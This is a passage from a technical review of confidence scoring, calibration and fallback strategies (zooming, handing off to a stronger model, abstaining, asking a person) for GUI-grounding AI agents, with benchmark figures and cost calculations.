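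Kumar and colleagues found that the choice of score carries over fairly well between datasets. They ranked their 27 uncertainty scores by AUROC for each pairing of an agent with a dataset, then compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.705, and for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro it was 0.969. A developer could pick a score on one dataset and expect it to remain among the better ones on another, provided the agent stays the same. The comparison doesn't depend on the scores' actual values, so it is no evidence that the old threshold still works. Developers using commercial models have to choose a score again, because the correlation with the open models' rankings averaged only 0.08.

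Kumar and colleagues also tested using calibration to draw a disc around the click instead of accepting or rejecting it. The simplest version measures the distance from each calibration click to the centre of its target and uses, say, the 90th percentile of those distances as the disc's radius. On similar screens, about 90% of the discs should then contain the target's centre. Adjusting the radius to each click's uncertainty made the discs 40% to 60% smaller when the score was well calibrated. But they warn that the discs can contain the target less often than intended when the calibration data don't match the test data.

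### Applications, screens and languages

SafeGround's guarantee requires the calibration clicks and the later clicks to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random splits of one benchmark meet this condition by design. When a split uses a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration, each application contributes about 14 calibration tasks and 55 test tasks. The test shows that the cut-off holds for new tasks in the same 23 programs. A company that calibrates on Photoshop and Excel and then deploys the agent in its own accounting software has no such assurance.

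The guarantee can fail for one application even when it holds overall, because it limits only the average error rate. Suppose 23 applications supply equal numbers of accepted clicks. If 22 of them have an error rate of 3% and the last has 49%, the average is 5%. Someone who works only in that last application would see about half of the agent's accepted clicks go wrong.

Wang and colleagues report no error rates by application. Zhang and colleagues break down HyperClick's results by platform, by type of software and for Chinese phone apps, but only for accuracy. HyperClick-7B is right 82.9% of the time on the Chinese apps, which doesn't show whether its stated confidence is as reliable there as on English screens. The breakdowns do show that accuracy varies. On another benchmark, UI-I2E-Bench, the same model scores 84.2% on the web and 67.5% on desktops, and 84.8% when the instruction names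 the target explicitly but 71.4% when it only implies it. A cut-off calibrated on explicit instructions could therefore let through more errors when users only imply the target, even if the screens stay the same.

Screen resolution can change the score as well as the agent's accuracy. Patch entropy tends to rise with the number of patches, so a cut-off set on a laptop screen could reject good clicks on a 4K monitor, and one set on the monitor could accept bad clicks on the laptop. Measuring spread over regions instead of patches should reduce the problem, but nobody appears to have tested a region-based cut-off across resolutions.

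Coordinate digits have a similar weakness if the model writes raw pixels. On a fixed grid, changing the hundreds digit by one always moves the click by the same share of the screen, but in raw pixels that share depends on the display. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel coordinates at varying resolutions, Li and colleagues found that PACE's weights lowered the AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2. They also tested UI-TARS-1.5 on 4,916 phone clicks with a fixed screen of 924 by 2100 pixels. The thousands digit hardly varied, yet PACE gave it most of the weight. Ignoring that digit raised the gain over equal weights from 0.020 to 0.061. A formula that works on one screen format may therefore need adjusting for another before anyone sets a threshold.

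For safety-critical use, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring each application separately and rebuilding the calibration set when conditions change. The main obstacle is labelling, because someone has to check whether each click was right. Monitoring only the accepted clicks would require fewer labels and would still detect a rising error rate among them, but it wouldn't show whether the cut-off had started to reject good clicks.

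A test on held-out applications would need no new labels. A researcher could set the cut-off on 22 of ScreenSpot-Pro's 23 applications, measure the error rate among accepted clicks on the remaining one, and repeat this until each application has been held out once. The records Kumar and colleagues released would provide most of the data. With 69 tasks per application and half of the clicks accepted, each error rate would rest on about 35 clicks. That is enough to detect an application where the error rate is 30% instead of the intended 5%, but too few to tell 5% from 10%.

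## What the agent does when confidence is low

The right cut-off for a confidence score depends on how serious a wrong click would be and on what the agent does instead of clicking. The agent can look at the screen again, pass the decision to a stronger model, stop, or ask a person.

### The cost of a wrong click

Let p be the probability that the click is correct, C the cost of a wrong click, and c the cost of asking someone who always knows the right answer. The expected cost of clicking is (1 − p)C, so the agent should click only if

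(1 − p)C < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/C

If a wrong click costs 20 times as much as a question, p must exceed 0.95. These invented costs show how far the cut-off can move within one application:

| What the wrong click does | Cost, in questions | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong menu | 0.5 | None, always click |
| Loads the wrong page and loses a half-filled form | 4 | 75% |
| Overwrites a file that has a backup | 20 | 95% |
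| Sends a payment | 1,000 | 99.9% |

No score discussed so far can meet the target in the last row. By the calculation in the previous section, certifying an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 accepted clicks with no errors. Having the agent ask before every payment, whatever the score, is more practical.

The harm from a wrong click also depends on where it lands. Suppose an agent wants to press "Archive" in an email program, and its attention map puts 0.9 of the weight there and 0.1 somewhere else. The spread is the same whether the 0.1 is on blank space or on "Delete", but the risk is greater if it is on "Delete". An agent with a map over regions could account for this by multiplying each region's share by the harm a click there would do, if the shares were calibrated and the agent knew what each region did.

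If the helper can also be wrong, the agent should click when p > 1 − c/C − e, where e is the helper's error rate on the clicks it receives. With C = 20c and e = 0.1, the cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The clicks the helper receives are probably harder than average, so its overall error rate would probably underestimate e.

### Looking again

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, let the agent take a closer look only when it seems unsure. The method needs no training and works with models that write a box around the target:

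1. The model predicts eight boxes at a temperature of 0.9.
2. The software computes the average overlap between pairs of boxes. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so it runs from 0 to 1.
3. It adds the average token probability, which gives a score between 0 and 2.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the agent clicks the centre of the box that agrees with the most others.
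5. Otherwise, the software crops the screenshot around the predictions and enlarges the crop, and the model answers once more at a temperature of 0.

The threshold for UI-Venus-7B, a model trained for GUI tasks, is 1.0 on ScreenSpot-Pro. A score can exceed this threshold even when two icons clearly compete. If four of the eight boxes coincide on one icon and four on another, 24 of the 56 ordered pairs overlap fully, so the average overlap is 0.43. With a token probability of 0.9, the score is 1.33, and the agent clicks one of the two icons without looking again.

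A shift of a given size lowers the overlap term more for small targets than for large ones. Two boxes 20 pixels square, offset horizontally by 10 pixels, have an overlap of 0.33, while the same offset between boxes 200 pixels wide gives 0.90. Patch entropy has the opposite bias, since it is higher for large elements.

The size of the crop depends on how far the predictions scatter. UI-Zoomer drops the two boxes farthest from the median centre and computes, for each axis,

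σ² = (variance of the box centres) + (average of (box size / 4)²)

The crop is a square with sides of 2γσ or 512 pixels, whichever is greater, where σ is the larger of the values for the two axes. The scale γ is 2.5 for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. If the centres have a standard deviation of 300 pixels and the boxes are 40 pixels wide, σ is about 300 pixels and each side is about 1,500 pixels. If the centres nearly coincide, each side is 512 pixels.

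When the six remaining boxes are split evenly between two icons, the crop is wide enough to show both. But if six of the eight original boxes are on one icon and two are on a distant one, the filter removes those two. The crop then shows only the first icon, so if the distant icon was the target, the agent can't find it by looking closer.

These are the accuracy results on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Model | Alone | With UI-Zoomer |
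|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| GUI-G²-7B | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 59.2% | 67.8% |

UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on icons rose from 22.9% to 35.4%, whereas GUI-Actor's verifier had barely helped its agent with icons. Zooming in can find targets that all the existing predictions missed. At least one of eight samples from UI-Venus-7B was right in 58.2% of the tasks, so even perfect selection among those samples would have scored 3.6 points less than UI-Zoomer.

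### How much the confidence test adds

Most of this gain seems to come from zooming rather than from choosing when to zoom. Tang and colleagues also tested the overlap and the token probability separately, with the threshold still at 1.0. Neither score can exceed 1, so unless the researchers rescaled them, the agent zoomed in on every screen in both tests. Accuracy was 60.8% and 61.1%, compared with 61.8% for the combined score. Choosing when to zoom therefore added about one point at most. The 0.3-point gap between the two single-score results suggests how much accuracy varies from run to run.

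The adaptive crop has a similarly small advantage. A fixed crop 0.3 times the screen's size scored 61.35%, about seven fewer correct clicks than the variance-based crop. The threshold and γ are tuned for each model and benchmark, so this advantage may not carry over to a new application.

Jiang and colleagues' ZoomClick zooms in on every screen and does better with the same model, raising UI-Venus-7B from 50.3% to 65.7%. To test agreement, the model first predicts one point on the whole screenshot and one on each quarter of it. If the nearest of the four quarter predictions is close enough to the whole-screen prediction, zooming starts from that quarter prediction. Otherwise, it starts from the whole-screen prediction. Each further step halves the width and height of the view around the latest prediction, down to a minimum size.

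Jiang and colleagues advise developers to "intervene only where necessary, and intervene minimally" when correcting the starting point. This advice does not cover when to zoom. For UI-Venus-72B, the agreement test raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.1%. When a vision-language model chose the starting region instead, accuracy was 69.0%, lower than with no correction. As with the self-ratings in the verifier section, agreement between predictions was more useful than a model's stated judgement.

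Zooming on every screen does some harm. Jiang and colleagues sorted the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks by how UI-Venus-72B's answers changed over four zoom steps. In one group, the model was right at first but wrong after zooming, because distractors stood out more without the surrounding context. This group contains about 42 screens (estimated from rounded percentages), or under 3% of the benchmark, while the model gained 11.7 points overall.

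Zooming helps less on easy screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, where UI-Venus-7B is right 94.0% of the time on its own, UI-Zoomer raised accuracy only to 94.9%. Tang and colleagues found that zooming on nearly every screen there made accuracy lower than with no zooming and almost doubled the running time. A confidence test is therefore most useful when the agent is usually right, because unnecessary zooming can turn a correct click into a wrong one.

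An attention-based agent could run this test with less computation, because it can measure the spread of its attention map after one run. UI-Zoomer makes eight predictions before deciding whether to make a ninth. GUI-AIMA already uses its map to choose an area to enlarge on high-resolution screens. Zhou and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter version scores 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, presumably with this second pass, and 53.8% without zooming. They describe the second pass as a standard step for such screens, with no confidence test before it. Researchers could record the spread of each first map and check whether it predicts which clicks the second pass corrects.

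### Why spread can call for opposite responses

Cropping gives each element more pixels and removes other elements that might attract the model. *UI-Zoomer* emphasises the extra pixels, since the gains were largest on high-resolution screens and small icons. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* emphasises removing distractions, since its controlled experiments indicate that models already understand the target well enough but lack a stable focus on cluttered, high-resolution screens.

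The paper's remedy is to train the model so that its prediction on the full screenshot agrees with its predictions on enlarged crops. This added 3.8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the model still needs only a single run. If unstable focus is the main problem, scattered attention is a reasonable cue to zoom in. But the gain is much smaller than UI-Zoomer's or ZoomClick's, so extra pixels could still account for much of the benefit of zooming, though the models may differ.

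RADAR, a method for satellite images by Liu and colleagues, does not crop when attention is diffuse. It first prompts the model to locate the relevant area and crops there if the attention map passes the focus test. If the map fails, the model answers from the full image. After the first crop, RADAR prompts the model to identify what the area shows and crops again if the new map passes. If the new map fails, the model answers from the first crop.

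If the model can't find the target, any crop is likely to show the wrong place, so RADAR first tests whether attention is focused and doesn't crop if it isn't. Concentrated attention with a wrong answer means the model has found the target but can't see it clearly, which a closer view can fix. With RADAR, Qwen3-VL's score on LHRS-Bench, a set of questions about remote-sensing images, rose from 65.35% to 67.73%. A simpler method that crops by relative attention lowered it to 63.51%. Liu and colleagues report tests that remove each zoom stage but none that removes the focus test, so it isn't clear how much the decision not to crop contributes.

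UI-Zoomer and RADAR disagree less than they seem to, because both keep the full view when a model's predictions scatter evenly over the screen. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, UI-Zoomer's formula then gives a square wider than the screen, so the agent processes the whole image again. The methods differ when the predictions cluster in a few places, in which case UI-Zoomer zooms in on the area containing them.

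The shape of the map is therefore more useful than a single number for spread. The responses below follow from the reasoning behind these methods, not from a direct comparison:

| Attention map | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Several regions close together | Similar icons in one toolbar | Enlarge the area that contains them all |
| Two regions far apart | Two controls that fit the instruction | Check each one separately |
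| Nearly uniform | The target is hard to find or missing | Keep the full view, scroll, wait or ask |
| One region on a small target | A possible near miss | Enlarge the area around it |

When attention is split between two distant regions, a crop wide enough for both barely enlarges either. If the split is even and the regions are 1,000 pixels apart, the crop is a square about 2,500 pixels wide. The last row is a problem for any agent that zooms only when its attention is spread out, because attention can be concentrated even when the click narrowly misses a tiny icon. Zooming also doesn't resolve every case in the first row. In the failures that Tang and colleagues illustrate, the targets were tiny and sat among similar-looking icons, and the model still chose wrongly after zooming in.

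### Passing the click to a stronger model

SafeGround offers another response. When the dispersion of ten sampled clicks is above its calibrated cut-off, the agent discards its own click and sends the task to Gemini 3 Pro. Wang and colleagues tested this cascade on four-fifths of ScreenSpot-Pro, where Gemini alone was right 53.3% of the time. These are the results when at most 34% of the clicks that the local agent keeps may be wrong:

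| Local agent | Alone | With Gemini for uncertain clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 55.2% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5% | 53.4% |

The cascade raises GUI-Actor-2VL-7B's accuracy by 14.4 points, but Gemini alone is the fairer baseline, and the cascade beats it by 1.9 points, or about 24 clicks in 1,265. This gain can come only from the clicks that GUI-Actor keeps, where it must be right more often than Gemini would have been. Holo1.5-7B does best, probably because it is about as accurate as Gemini overall and makes mistakes on different screens.

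Wang and colleagues show the share of clicks sent to Gemini only in a graph, but the accuracy figures imply a minimum. GUI-Actor is right on 40.8% of all test clicks. If at least 66% of the clicks it keeps are right, it can keep at most 40.8/66, or 62%, of all clicks, so at least 38% must go to Gemini. The score's AUROC of 0.816 suggests that the share is roughly 55% to 65%, if scores are normally distributed. The cascade thus saves perhaps four calls to Gemini in ten, but needs ten local predictions per task.

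The 34% limit doesn't apply to the cascade as a whole, because Gemini's clicks go ahead without any check. As a result, 44.8% of all clicks are still wrong. Sending the decision to Gemini is not a safeguard at this error rate if the action can't be undone.

Much stronger helpers now exist, so a local agent should hand over more of its clicks. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro implies an error rate of 7.3%. If a wrong click is 20 times as bad as a call to the helper, the agent should click on its own only when its confidence is above 1 − 0.05 − 0.073, or about 0.88. It would keep those clicks mainly to save money and time or to keep screenshots private.

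Another option is to run several agents and use the click from the most confident one. Li and colleagues tried this with six agents on 512 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. They compared the agents' confidence using PACE, their weighted entropy of the coordinate digits. Accuracy was 71.7%, versus 71.1% for always using the best single agent. The difference is about three clicks, and they treat it as noise. A score that ranks one agent's clicks well may not be comparable between agents.

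### Withholding the click

An agent can also withhold the click. As the previous section noted, using PACE to withhold the less confident half of EvoCUA-8B's ScreenSpot-Pro clicks stops 78.6% of the wrong ones, but 19% of the clicks the agent still carries out are wrong. Out of 100 clicks, the agent carries out about 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and withholds about 15 right ones and 35 wrong ones.

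Li and colleagues report accuracy for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of clicks. Subtracting each group from the next gives the accuracy within each band, which is what the cost rule needs:

| EvoCUA-8B's clicks, ranked by PACE | Accuracy | Click if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 97.7% | 43 questions |
| Next 10% | 88.7% | 9 questions |
| Next 30% | 73% | 3.7 questions |
| Bottom 50% | 30% | 1.4 questions |

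If a wrong click is as bad as asking 20 questions, the agent would have to ask about all but its most confident 10% of clicks. Even the accuracy figure for that 10% is based on at most three wrong clicks. Limiting the average error rate is not the same as applying this rule to each band, because the average can include a band with a higher error rate. The top 20% of clicks are right 93.2% of the time on average, but the less confident half of them are right only 88.7% of the time.

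Abstaining prevents the wrong click but doesn't complete the task. If the agent takes another screenshot and nothing has changed, it will probably propose the same click again. It needs another approach, such as scrolling, using a keyboard shortcut or asking the user.

### Asking a person

A person can say what the user wanted, which none of the automatic checks can do. The agent could show the screenshot with the proposed click marked and ask for approval. Li and colleagues list human review among the uses of PACE, but they evaluate the score against benchmark labels, without users. Their results can still show how many approval requests a user would get.

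EvoCUA-8B is right about 91% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2, and withholding the least confident 10% of its clicks stops 36.7% of the wrong ones. Per 100 clicks, the agent would ask 10 questions to catch about 3 errors, or 30 questions to catch about 6.5. In both cases, most of the questions would be about clicks that were right. With a more accurate agent, that share would be even larger unless the confidence score also got better at identifying wrong clicks.

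People can also approve wrong clicks. The marked element may be an icon they don't recognise, or the marker may sit on the border between two buttons. After many needless questions, they may also stop looking closely. If a reviewer misses a share m of the wrong clicks, asking prevents only the remaining 1 − m, and the rule becomes

p > 1 − c / (C(1 − m))

If a wrong click is 20 times as bad as asking, a reviewer who misses half of the errors lowers the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90. It is then worth asking less often, even though more errors get through. To set the cut-off properly, a developer would have to measure m with real users and wrong clicks that the agent proposed, since these may look more plausible than random ones.

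### Over a whole task

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each click is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 20 correct clicks in a row is p²⁰. That chance is 36% at 95% accuracy per click and 82% at 99%. Raising it to 90% requires about 99.5% accuracy per click.

Applying the same calculation to EvoCUA-8B's ScreenSpot-v2 results gives a rough picture of what questions could buy. It assumes that a person always supplies the right click when the agent asks:

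| Clicks withheld | Questions in a 20-click task | Wrong clicks carried out, per 100 clicks | Chance of no wrong click in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.0 | 15% |
| 10% | 2 | 5.7 | 31% |
| 30% | 6 | 2.5 | 60% |

Asking the user six questions during a 20-click task would quadruple the chance of finishing it without an error, but the user might prefer to do the task themselves. The agent could ask fewer questions by applying a strict cut-off only to actions that are hard to undo.

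The calculation underestimates success on tasks where the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. If the agent recovers from four out of five wrong clicks, 95% accuracy per click has the same effect as 99%. The calculation may also be off because errors are not independent. An agent that misreads an icon will probably misread it each time it appears, which concentrates the failures in fewer tasks.

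There is little evidence from complete tasks. Li and colleagues note that their results don't establish how abstention affects long tasks, and Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also score single clicks rather than whole tasks. The whole-task results described earlier are for critics that judge each proposed action, and they are mixed. GUI-Critic-R1 helped one agent and made another worse, so a check that stops some wrong clicks can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.
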